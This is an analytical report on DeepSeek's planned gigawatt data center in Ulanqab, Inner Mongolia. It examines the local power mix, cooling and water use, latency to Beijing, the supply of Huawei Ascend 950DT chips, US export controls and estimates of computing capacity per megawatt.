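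Descriptions of Ulanqab often overstate how green its electricity is. Envision, a wind turbine maker that has opened a data center in the city, told Global Times that wind and solar generate 67% of the area's electricity. Zhao, Fan and Han, in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, also give 67% as the "local green power ratio". But Zhao (2024), in *乌兰察布绿色算力引资超200亿 助力数字经济发展*, gave 67% as the maximum share of their electricity that computing companies in Inner Mongolia could buy from wind and solar producers. Wind and solar made up 52% of Ulanqab's generating capacity at the time, and their share of output would have been lower because turbines and panels are idle more often than coal plants. The 67% was probably a limit on purchases that people later repeated as a description of the supply. CBS News visited in November 2026 and reported that fossil fuels were still the main source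 of power there.

Alibaba says green power covers 90% of the electricity its Ulanqab data center consumes. That can still be true, because a company can buy certificates and renewable contracts to cover a far larger share of its consumption than the local average. But it does not mean the data center would keep running if the coal plants shut down.

AI data centers also strain a grid through sudden changes in demand, which annual totals do not capture. When thousands of chips start or stop calculating together, a gigawatt-scale site's demand can change by 10 MW almost instantly, according to Zhao and colleagues. Losing the whole load at once would be worse, and DeepSeek's site alone could drop 1,000 MW. In July 2024 a small voltage disturbance in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, which removed 1,500 MW of demand from the grid within seconds.

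Large batteries help with both problems. Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* reports that SemiAnalysis expects a group of Ulanqab data centers to run largely independently of the public grid, with their own wind farms, solar farms and batteries. Two companies involved are well placed to do this because Envision makes turbines and batteries, and VNET works with the battery maker CATL. DeepSeek has no energy business and has not announced a supplier. It could join the shared park or hire an energy company. The landlord would normally arrange the power for any capacity DeepSeek leases.

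### Cooling with outdoor air

Ulanqab's average temperature is 4.3°C, so operators can use outdoor air instead of chillers for much of the year. In CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres*, the manager of a campus run by the cloud company UCloud in Ulanqab said that this works for eight to ten months a year. VNET uses outdoor air for nearly ten months and sprays water only on the hottest summer days. Zhao reported that natural cooling cuts energy use by 20–30% when the technology is otherwise the same.

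Inner Mongolia's government requires new data centers to keep their PUE below 1.2 and is phasing out old ones above 1.5. At 1.5, a data center with the 833 MW of equipment in the earlier example would draw 1,250 MW instead of 1,000. The extra electricity would total 2.2 billion kWh a year and cost roughly 0.7 billion yuan at Ulanqab's prices. The cold is therefore valuable but matters less than the cheap electricity, especially since a new data center in a warmer city would have a PUE below 1.5.

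Caixin Global also counts the city's altitude of 1,500 meters as an advantage. The altitude keeps the city cool, but a cubic meter of the thinner air carries away roughly 15% less heat than at sea level, so fans have to move more air.

The change to liquid cooling could reduce the advantage of Ulanqab's climate. UCloud already has liquid-cooled racks and plans more, because air cannot remove heat fast enough from the densest AI servers. Liquid-cooling systems can run warmer than air-cooled rooms, so outdoor air can cool them on more days of the year. The number of such days would rise in both Ulanqab and Beijing, and the gap between them would shrink.

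### Water

Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water, which is a problem in a dry place. Ulanqab has 484 cubic meters of water per person, less than a quarter of the national average, according to Lianhe Zaobao. CNA reported that local monitoring in May 2026 found some degree of drought on about 491,000 hectares of farmland.

The industry still uses little water. Ulanqab's water bureau says that big data companies used 1.54 million cubic meters in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's total. Regional rules forbid data centers from cooling with groundwater, and VNET says that all its cooling water is treated wastewater. UCloud estimates that its air-cooled chillers use 92% less water than conventional systems with evaporative towers.

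Dividing the industry's water use by its electricity use gives about 0.36 liters per kWh in 2025. At that rate, a one-gigawatt site would use about 3.1 million cubic meters a year, twice what the whole industry used in 2025 but less than 1% of the city's consumption. The city produces about 72 million cubic meters of reclaimed water a year, of which some 30 million have no user yet, according to UA.News' *Ulanqab in China signs 109 computing center projects*. DeepSeek would need about a tenth of that unused water. At the same rate, all 15 GW of commitments would need 47 million cubic meters, more than the 30 million available.

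Water is therefore not much of an obstacle for DeepSeek's project, but it could limit the city's wider plans. Data centers that spray or evaporate water need most of it in summer, when a drought would also hit farmers hardest. The bureau's figure presumably also leaves out the water that coal plants use to generate the data centers' electricity. An industry official warned Olcott and Wu that water could become a problem as the sector grows. When Xi Jinping visited the city on 16 October 2026, he asked for computing to develop in coordination with electricity and water, according to HK01's *草原何以成算力高地？百個數據中心進駐 烏蘭察布首8月營收57億* (2026).

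### Four milliseconds from Beijing

A signal takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Ulanqab to Beijing and back, according to Chen. This is close to the physical limit of 3.5 milliseconds, which is how long light takes to make the 700-kilometer round trip through a straight optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Zhao and colleagues report 4.2 milliseconds and Xinhua reports "under 5", both consistent with Chen's figure.

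The delay hardly matters for a chatbot. The round trip between Beijing and Ulanqab would add about 1.5% to V4.1-Flash's median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token. It would not slow the rest of the answer, because the server sends each token without waiting for the previous one to arrive. Guangzhou is about 2,000 kilometers from Ulanqab, so the round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds, which a user would probably not notice either. Even an agent in Beijing that sent 100 requests one after another would wait less than half a second longer in total.

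Language models spend far longer computing an answer than the signal spends travelling. This makes the common objections to serving eastern users from western data centers much less convincing for language models than for work that needs an answer within a few milliseconds, such as the high-speed trading and online games that Wang mentioned. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* argues that western centers cannot serve eastern users without worse response times, and an executive told Zhao and colleagues that moving inference out of the east is nearly impossible. Wang also sees training moving west and inference moving east. Ulanqab, however, is unusually close to a big city. It has the official role of supplying Beijing and Tianjin, while remoter centers concentrate on training, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is converting farmland into data centers*.

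Distance from users matters even less for training, but the chips need fast links because they exchange results constantly, in some cases within millionths of a second. DeepSeek would therefore want all the chips for one training run in the same place, and 4 milliseconds would be a long delay if it tried to split a run between Ulanqab and Beijing. The executive said that sending the largest training datasets from east to west by network might take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. For some customers, the cost of bandwidth could also cancel out the savings on electricity. This is less of a problem for a chatbot, because text takes up little space.

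### East Data, West Computing and the risk of idle data centers

China's government approved eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters in February 2022, under a policy known as East Data, West Computing. According to People's Daily's *China's east-to-west computing resource transfer project in full swing*, the policy was meant to serve the crowded east from regions with more energy and a better climate, and to develop the poorer west. Ulanqab's data centers belong to the Horinger cluster, which also includes Hohhot's. Since 2024 Inner Mongolia's government has steered new data centers of 3,000 or more standard racks into that cluster and denied its support policies to large projects elsewhere in the region. A company that wants to build a big site in Inner Mongolia therefore has few other options.

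The policy has moved a lot of construction. The research group BloombergNEF found that the north and northwest have more than half of China's planned data center capacity, according to The Star. BloombergNEF also warned that official enthusiasm could produce the same overcapacity seen in other Chinese industries.

Some data centers are already underused. The Strategist reports utilization as low as 20–30% at some western sites, against a policy goal of more than 60%, and Zhao and colleagues found that some centers stayed at 10–20% for years. The technology company Tencent estimated that Chinese computing centers used less than 30% of their GPU capacity on average, according to El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta*. In Ulanqab, companies have built 720,000 server racks and operate 460,000 of them, or 64%, according to local authorities' figures in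 Global Times.

These numbers measure different things. A rack may be out of operation because the building is new or because its owner cannot get chips, while low GPU use can mean that software is leaving the chips idle. Ulanqab's 64% is therefore not evidence of weak demand, and there are signs that demand is strong. Caixin Global reported that Alibaba Cloud ran out of capacity in the city after demand jumped in late 2023. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Olcott and Wu that there was no risk of overbuilding because token use was growing so fast, but he was unsure whether the data centers would get enough chips.

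In response to this risk, the government now requires large projects to get national approval before construction. Companies can also build more cautiously. The head of one computing company in Horinger told the Spanish news agency EFE, in a report published by El Español, that the company installs only the capacity customers have ordered, plus 10% for peaks in demand.

DeepSeek is in a better position than a landlord who builds before finding tenants, because it has its own users and has said that it lacks the computing power to serve them. It is more likely to finish a hall and not have enough chips to fill it, in which case it would save on electricity but still have to pay for the building.

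### What the city gains and loses

Data centers bring Ulanqab less money than their size suggests. The computing industry there had revenue of 6.835 billion yuan in 2025 and paid 368 million yuan in tax, according to the Xinhua report in Global Times, which called the returns modest compared with the investment. HK01 reported revenue of 5.68 billion yuan for the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, revenue for the year would rise 25% to about 8.5 billion yuan, while electricity use roughly doubled. The industry therefore seems to be earning less per kilowatt-hour than before, although the two revenue figures may not cover exactly the same companies, and new sites use power before they earn much.

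Liu Huansuo, deputy director of the city's big data administration, warned that cheap power and land alone would make the region little more than "landlords of server rooms". An official plan for 2026–2028 aims to turn Ulanqab into a "Token Capital", where local businesses sell and use AI services as well as house the machines. Huang Zhiqiang, a senior regional official, similarly told China Daily that Inner Mongolia should use its wind and sun to power computing instead of exporting raw resources. Building these local businesses will be difficult because the chips, models and most of the customers come from elsewhere. DeepSeek, for example, is based in Hangzhou, so its revenue from a model that runs in Ulanqab would go there.

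Xinhua estimates employment at about 100 jobs per 100 mu of land, or 15 per hectare. That is few for such expensive buildings, but more than farming provides. Zhang Zhiyong, a potato farmer interviewed by CNA, had worked a little over 1.3 hectares, so 100 mu would hold about five such farms. But most of the new jobs go to people other than the farmers. Construction employs far more people, with nearly 30,000 workers at 22 projects in the city's high-tech zone, but many come from other parts of China and will leave when construction ends. Local authorities count more than 10,000 job opportunities from computing projects so far, but only about 1,600 people employed in related industries such as cabinet making and data labeling.

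Guizhou, a southwestern province that started building data centers earlier, is a discouraging precedent. Its economy grew by 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was second to last in China and it took on heavy debts, according to figures from a Taiwanese research institute in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. The data centers may explain little of this, since Guizhou was already poor and borrowed for many other things, but they clearly did not raise wages much.

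Some residents have lost land. Zhang gave up about 0.7 hectares for more than 200,000 yuan, enough to stop working, though Zhang still grows potatoes on a small plot. According to Antena 3, a restaurant owner told CNN about having to move, and said that the area was dirtier but the number of customers had doubled. A 72-year-old farmer told CBS News that the construction had not affected his land. Such interviews probably understate the complaints, because China's government rarely tolerates protest and people who lost out have good reason not to tell a foreign television crew.

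## The chips: Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the limits on Nvidia

Bloomberg's July story did not say which chips DeepSeek would use in Ulanqab. On 4 September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators in Inner Mongolia, citing people familiar with the matter. DeepSeek would use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them, according to Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?* Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push* explains that the chips would fill only part of the planned gigawatt-scale capacity, and Huawei's output would largely determine how fast DeepSeek could install them.

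The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* tied the order to the Ulanqab site but gave neither a number nor a chip model. It also noted that nobody had disclosed whether DeepSeek had signed a contract. Neither company has officially confirmed the plan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The 160,000 figure is therefore best read as the number of chips DeepSeek wants, which may differ from what Huawei has agreed to deliver.

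DeepSeek's installation would be very large by Chinese standards. In September, Huawei and China Telecom opened a cluster in Shanghai with room for 1,024 of the same chips, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*. DeepSeek's would be at least 156 times as large. But China could have several clusters of similar size by the time the Inner Mongolia site opens, according to Mint.

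### The chip and the system around it

Huawei published the main specifications a year before Bloomberg's report. Eric Xu's keynote speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), described two chips that share one processor design and differ in memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory that Huawei designed itself, which it can read at 4 terabytes (TB) per second. It performs one quadrillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about half the speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but the two chips have comparable memory bandwidth, according to Epoch AI.

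Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 950DTs with optical cables to work as a single computer. Each chip can exchange 2 TB per second with the others. A full SuperPoD has 160 cabinets and covers about 1,000 square meters. At that size, 160,000 chips would fill about 19.5 SuperPoDs, with roughly 3,100 cabinets covering about two hectares. Power and cooling equipment would take up much more space.

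DeepSeek may not use full SuperPoDs, however. Huawei first planned the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, then moved its debut on Huawei Cloud up to August. In June TrendForce (2026) relayed a Chinese report that DeepSeek was expected to be among the first users. In early December UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* quoted Eric Xu as saying that the 950DT SuperPoD was still being tested and that volume supply was due around the end of the year. But DeepSeek was already serving customers on 950DTs by then, in a configuration whose name, UBL128, suggests groups of 128 chips.

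### Why memory matters so much for inference

A language model first processes the user's whole input, a stage called prefill, and then writes the answer one token at a time, a stage called decode. During prefill all the input tokens are available at once, so a chip can fetch a weight from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens. Prefill speed therefore usually depends on how fast the chip does arithmetic. During decode each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token and does very little arithmetic with each weight.

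The 950DT can perform 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A weight stored in one byte needs only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. If the chip generated an answer for a single user, it would spend less than 1% of the time on arithmetic and the rest waiting for memory.

The usual remedy is to generate answers for many users at once, so that each weight is read once for all of them. On these figures, about 125 tokens have to share each reading before arithmetic becomes the limit. A model like V4.1-Flash needs far more than 125 users to reach that point, because it uses only 16 billion of its 552 billion parameters for each output token. If tokens were spread evenly over the parameters, the system would need about 4,300 conversations at once. The true number is lower because some parts of the model are used for every token.

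Serving so many users requires memory that is large as well as fast, because each conversation needs its own cache, although all users can share the same weights. Four 950DTs could hold V4.1-Flash at one byte per parameter, but they would have only 24 GB in total left for caches. If DeepSeek spreads the model over 64 chips, the weights take up 8.6 GB on each and leave about 135 GB on each for caches. Tokens then have to travel between chips to reach the parameters they need, so the links matter for inference too.

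DeepSeek recently went from groups of 32 chips to groups of 64, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Output per chip rose from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second, while the speed for each user rose slightly, from 200 to 212. Each chip therefore went from serving about 12 users at once to about 32. The larger groups don't account for all of the gain, because DeepSeek and Huawei also improved the software.

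The 950DT is still well behind Nvidia's recent chips. Zaobao reported from DeepSeek's data that each 950DT earns the company 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, about 37% of what an unnamed competing chip earns. TecnoAndroid identifies the competitor as an Nvidia Blackwell-class chip. Because DeepSeek's prices are the same for both chips, the 37% mostly reflects how many tokens each can process. It implies that one Blackwell does the work of about 2.7 Ascends, a better ratio for Huawei than Liang Wenfeng's reported rule of thumb of four. DeepSeek published no figures for chip prices, energy or maintenance, so the data do not show which chip is cheaper to run.

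TecnoAndroid attributes the result to memory bandwidth, but its own numbers only partly support this. The 950DT has 50% of the bandwidth of Nvidia's GB200 but about 30% of its decode speed, and 17% of its 8-bit arithmetic speed but 33% of its prefill speed. If decode speed depended only on bandwidth and prefill speed only on arithmetic speed, the percentages in each pair would match. Software and the links between chips probably explain much of the difference. DeepSeek also designed V4.1-Flash with this hardware in mind, so another company's model might run less well on it.

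### Why DeepSeek would train elsewhere

Training a model takes more arithmetic per token than running it. The chips pass text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, then work backward to calculate how each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Training also handles many tokens at once, as prefill does, so it depends most on arithmetic speed, where the 950DT is weakest.

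The chips also depend on one another much more in training than in inference. In a large training run, thousands of them work on different pieces of text and have to combine their corrections before any of them can start the next step. One slow chip or link delays the rest, and a failure can send the whole run back to its last saved copy. In inference, 160,000 chips in groups of 64 would form 2,500 groups that can work separately, and DeepSeek would lose 0.04% of its capacity if one group failed.

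Software is another obstacle. Huawei's CANN, the software that lets programs use its chips, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek can tune inference code by hand because a finished model performs the same calculations for months. It has rewritten its libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication to run on Ascend. Training code changes more often as researchers try new methods, and it needs a correct backward version of every calculation. A small numerical error is also more serious in training, because it can build up over weeks and ruin the model instead of spoiling one answer.

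Training on Chinese chips is still possible. Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as decode, and Outlook Business reports that the delivery company Meituan said in June it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips. DeepSeek had looked into training on Huawei processors, according to Mint. It probably decided that the delays and failed runs were not worth accepting while it still had Nvidia chips. That decision could change before the site opens, since Huawei's large training system was not yet on sale in volume when Bloomberg reported the plan.

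Using the chips only for inference would make the project easier to build in stages, since a training cluster is much less useful until most of it is in place. DeepSeek could start serving users from the first finished hall and divide the 160,000 chips between its own buildings and leased ones without losing much.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Bloomberg's sources say Huawei will make only a few hundred thousand 950DTs in 2026, which Outlook Business reports as the "low hundreds of thousands". Epoch AI's median estimate is 320,000, out of 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds. By those estimates, DeepSeek's 160,000 would be half of the year's 950DTs and about 11% of all Ascends.

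The processor is hard to make because US export controls deny China the most advanced lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC therefore makes the Ascend 950 on older equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* explains that more of SMIC's chips are defective than those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. Huawei seems to have responded by using smaller pieces of silicon, which are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 has two pieces of about 400 square millimeters each, while Huawei's previous accelerator had two of about 665.

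HBM is the tighter limit, as the expected output of the two versions of the chip makes fairly clear. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 750,000 950PRs in 2026, more than twice the number of 950DTs. Both versions use the same processor design, but the 950PR probably uses slower memory that Chinese factories already make in large quantities. If processors were the main shortage, Huawei would have less reason to put so many of them in the weaker product.

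Epoch AI estimates that two Chinese companies, CXMT and XMC, could supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs in 2026, and that smuggled memory could equip another 80,000. But the 240,000 figure assumes a version with 96 GB. The same amount of memory would equip only 160,000 chips with the full 144 GB, which is the size of DeepSeek's entire order. If DeepSeek wants the full version, half of the output that Epoch AI estimates would therefore likely be too little to fill its order.

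Even that supply is uncertain. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer had HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei had not named the source of its own. Huawei may be getting more memory from smuggling or old stocks than Epoch AI assumed, or it may be making fewer 950DTs. Huawei could clear this up by naming its supplier, but that might make the supplier a target for US sanctions.

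DeepSeek also has to compete with richer customers. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba approached Huawei about new orders after V4 came out in April, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). In September, The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight component supplies. By December, some companies that had ordered in the previous two months faced a wait until the second half of 2027, according to UDN.

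Exports take a small additional share. Huawei has begun selling the 950DT in South Korea, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее* (2026). However, Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reported Eric Xu as saying that the company has no plans for large-scale exports because demand in China already exceeds supply.

Bloomberg's sources said filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year. The table shows how long 160,000 chips would take at different levels of production. The first row is one reading of "low hundreds of thousands", the second is Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, and the third assumes Huawei doubles that number.

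| 950DTs made per year | If DeepSeek gets 20% | If DeepSeek gets 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 320,000 | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| 640,000 | 15 months | 7.5 months |

A delivery time of slightly more than a year would thus require DeepSeek to get an unusually large share of Huawei's chips or Huawei to greatly increase production. Both are possible. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4 so that Huawei's engineers could adapt their systems to it. The resulting demand gives Huawei a good reason to favor DeepSeek. Epoch AI also expects Chinese HBM production to grow quickly. It estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028.

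The total for 2027 is harder to predict because Huawei will be changing products. It has moved its next chip, the 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027. Xu's 2025 plan gave the 960 series twice the computing power and twice the memory of the 950. If Huawei keeps to that, each 960DT will use as much HBM as two 950DTs, and making them will leave less for DeepSeek's order. DeepSeek might accept some of the newer chips instead, particularly for the part of the site that the 160,000 would not fill, in which case a count of 950DTs alone would understate what it had installed.

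### The Nvidia chips DeepSeek already uses

DeepSeek has continued to train on Nvidia accelerators, according to sources Bloomberg cited in September. It is unclear which chips it has, how many, and where they are. Its older Hopper chips could do some of the training, but the controversy is about the newer Blackwell chips.

The US official who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had used Blackwells also said the chips were in Inner Mongolia. According to *DeepSeek to expand computing power with new data center in China*, the official did not disclose the basis for Washington's assessment, and DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed it. Outsiders cannot check the claim without evidence such as a document, a photograph or a serial number. An intelligence agency might withhold good evidence, so the official's silence about sources is only a weak reason to believe or doubt the claim.

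If the official was right, the chips were almost certainly in a building that DeepSeek rented or already had, because its new campus did not yet exist. That would fit the signs that DeepSeek had machines in Ulanqab by spring. But the chips could have been in another of Inner Mongolia's data center cities, such as Hohhot, and DeepSeek would have needed an operations engineer in Ulanqab even if its servers there were legal.

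Blackwells have reached other Chinese sites. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reported that in November Bloomberg found loan documents for a Shanghai data center that listed the serial number of a rack with 72 Blackwells. A public warranty database confirmed the model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that such systems were too big to smuggle. Nothing in the report connects the Shanghai site to DeepSeek, but it makes the official's claim more believable by showing that a Chinese company could get the hardware. Nobody has published comparably strong evidence about DeepSeek.

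The inference code that DeepSeek released on 1 December runs on both the Ascend 950 and Nvidia's SM100 processors, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. SM100 is Nvidia's designation for a Blackwell processor. DeepSeek almost certainly needed access to some Blackwells to tune and measure its code, but it could have rented them outside China. The code is therefore much better evidence that DeepSeek has used Blackwells than that it has any in Inner Mongolia.

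### Why computing inside China became more valuable

Chinese companies had been able to get around the export controls by renting servers abroad, which let them use AI accelerators without importing them. In November 2026 the United States banned Chinese companies from this kind of remote access. ServerNews also mentions new restrictions on shipments of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the ban on remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of domestic alternatives.

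A data center full of Huawei chips is worth more to DeepSeek when neither it nor its Chinese competitors can rent Nvidia chips elsewhere. But those competitors now want the same Huawei chips, and UDN attributes the jump in 950DT orders to the November rules. If DeepSeek ordered before November, it would probably be ahead of them in the queue, but if it was still negotiating, it might have to wait longer and pay more.

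The rules could also change what DeepSeek does in Ulanqab. If it had been training on rented chips abroad, it would have to move that work to the Nvidia chips it has in China, obtain more of them illegally, or train on Huawei chips. Moving training to Huawei chips would take 950DTs away from serving users unless DeepSeek got more than 160,000.

DeepSeek might eventually supply some chips itself. The Next Web mentions a separate report that it is developing an inference chip with SMIC. Such a chip could leave out features that DeepSeek's models don't use, and so do more inference with the same amount of silicon. But SMIC is already busy making Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek's chip would also need scarce HBM unless it was designed around slower memory, like Huawei's 950PR. A new accelerator usually takes several years to get from design to mass production, so DeepSeek's chip is unlikely to fill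 much of the site by early 2028.

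## How much computing a gigawatt would give, and how other sites compare

VNET's campus is a useful basis for estimating how much computing DeepSeek would get from a gigawatt, because it is also in Ulanqab and probably also uses Huawei chips. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW of IT power, or about 557 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, one gigawatt of IT power would give about 557,000 H100e. If the whole site draws one gigawatt, 794 MW would reach the computing equipment at the earlier example's PUE of 1.26, giving about 442,000 H100e.

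Even 794 MW may be too high, since a site needs enough power for cooling on its hottest day. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for most other operators. At 1.4, a one-gigawatt site would have 714 MW for computing, enough for 398,000 H100e.

### How Epoch AI gets from cooling fans to chips

Satellite images don't show chips, so Epoch AI's researchers measure the cooling equipment outside the buildings. They count the chillers or cooling towers, note the number and size of the fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Since the electricity ends up as heat, they can then roughly estimate how much power the computing equipment can use.

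They then work out which chips the owner probably had at the time. They divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of server and network power, to get the number of chips. Finally, they multiply that number by the chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic and divide by the H100's speed, 1.979 petaflops. A petaflop is one quadrillion operations per second, and an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops.

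Epoch AI expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of 158 to 309 MW for VNET. An error in the power would affect the figure of 557 H100e per megawatt less, because the estimated number of chips would change by the same proportion. An error about the type of chip would affect it much more.

Other evidence can sometimes help check estimates based on cooling equipment. At Huawei's data center in Horinger, near Hohhot, the cooling equipment on four buildings implied 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI compared this with the capacity of the electrical substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

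### Newer Huawei chips would give less arithmetic

The VNET estimate assumes the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025. DeepSeek reportedly wants the newer 950DT, which does less arithmetic per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a building designed for Ascend 950 chips will add about 37,000 H100e and 135 MW, or 274 H100e per megawatt, about half the rate at VNET.

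Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* support this estimate. They list a cabinet of 64 950DT chips as using about 100 kilowatts and reaching 58.8 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. That is 297 H100e per megawatt, or about 261 after adding Epoch AI's usual 14% to the power for networking and other equipment.

The 950DT is less efficient on this measure because it needs about as much power as the 910C but calculates more slowly. Each 950DT's share of its cabinet's power is about 1.56 kilowatts. Huawei's older CloudMatrix system uses 559 kilowatts for 384 910Cs, or 1.46 kilowatts each, according to Shilov's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. But a 910C has about 76% of an H100's 8-bit speed, compared with about half for the 950DT, which has less silicon. This comparison slightly overstates the 910C's advantage, because its 8-bit speed applies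 only to whole numbers, while the 950DT can also use the 8-bit floating-point numbers common in training.

Nvidia's chips provide much more computing per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says Horinger has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, which uses Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Since Horinger has 81,000 H100e, Colossus 2 must have about 1.16 million. With 946 MW of IT power, that is about 1,220 H100e per megawatt. In Shilov's comparison, Nvidia's GB200 system was 2.3 times as efficient as CloudMatrix. Multiplying VNET's rate by 2.3 gives a similar figure of about 1,280.

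| Chips | H100e per MW | One gigawatt of IT power | 794 MW of IT power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 950DT, from Horinger's planned building | 274 | 274,000 | 218,000 |
| Ascend 910C, from VNET | 557 | 557,000 | 442,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, from Colossus 2 | 1,220 | 1.22 million | 970,000 |

Nvidia's lead is likely to grow. Epoch AI reports Nvidia's claim that its next generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Nvidia probably chose a measure that favors Rubin, so the improvement in 8-bit arithmetic may be smaller.

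### Why the gap is smaller for inference

A megawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do as much arithmetic as about 4.5 megawatts of Huawei's 950DTs. But DeepSeek wants the Huawei chips for inference, and writing an answer depends heavily on memory bandwidth. For each kilowatt it uses, a cabinet of 950DTs can read 2.6 terabytes per second and Nvidia's GB200 system about 4.0, so Nvidia's advantage in bandwidth is only about 1.6 times. The 910C is slightly behind the 950DT, at 2.2 terabytes per second per kilowatt.

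DeepSeek's own inference results fall between the two comparisons. In those results, the 950DT reaches about 30% of a GB200 chip's speed when writing answers and 33% when reading inputs. Counting its share of the system's power, each GB200 chip uses about 2 kilowatts and each 950DT uses 1.56. Per megawatt, the 950DTs would therefore do roughly 40% as much inference as the GB200s. DeepSeek could get considerably more use out of a gigawatt of Huawei chips than the H100e total implies, at least with models it designs for them.

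### What the first 160,000 chips would provide

Huawei also described a cluster of 64 SuperPoDs with 524 exaflops of 8-bit computing when it announced the 950DT, as Peddie reported in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn’t so super*. At 8,192 chips per SuperPoD, the cluster would have 524,288 chips, running at about one petaflop each. The 160,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants would reach 160 exaflops at that speed, or about 81,000 H100e.

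The systems Huawei now sells are slightly slower than that. At the speed of the liquid-cooled cabinet, 160,000 chips would give 74,000 H100e. Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* lists a total speed of 6.43 petaflops for an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs, and at that speed the same number of chips would give 65,000 H100e. In every case, the batch would have less computing capacity than VNET's campus has now, but about three times the 24,500 H100e implied by Patel and colleagues' early-2025 estimate of DeepSeek's Nvidia chips.

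The batch would fill 2,500 liquid-cooled cabinets and use 250 MW, based on Huawei's power figures for these complete systems. Adding 14% for networking and other equipment brings the IT power to 285 MW. That is 29% of the available IT power if the gigawatt covers only IT equipment, or 36% of the 794 MW available if it covers the whole site. Air-cooled servers would need about 331 MW, because each uses up to 14.5 kilowatts for eight chips.

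These estimates fit the September report that the chips would fill only part of the planned capacity. Filling the whole site with 950DTs would take about 446,000 chips if it has 794 MW of IT power, or 562,000 if it has a gigawatt. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026. DeepSeek might fill the remaining capacity with later chips. Huawei's 960DT would provide more computing from the same power if it doubles the 950DT's speed without doubling its power use.

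DeepSeek's published results imply that one 950DT can generate answers for about 32 users at once, so the batch of 160,000 could still serve about 5 million. The real number would be lower because some chips would have to process the users' long inputs.

### How the project compares with other Chinese sites

According to 凤凰网, Bloomberg wrote in July that a one-gigawatt data center would be far larger than any a Chinese company had in operation. A week later, the energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 GW. Two other projects could also make Bloomberg's comparison out of date before DeepSeek's site opens.

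| Site | Running now | Planned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW; 123,000 H100e | 700 MW; 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Huawei, Horinger | 170 MW; 81,000 H100e | 351 MW; 141,000 H100e in early 2028 |
| Envision Galaxy Campus, Ulanqab | Unknown | 2 GW; up to one million accelerators |
| Z.ai | Unknown | 1 GW |
| DeepSeek's first 160,000 chips | None | About 285 MW; 65,000–81,000 H100e |
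| DeepSeek's full gigawatt, if all 950DTs | None | 794–1,000 MW; 218,000–274,000 H100e |

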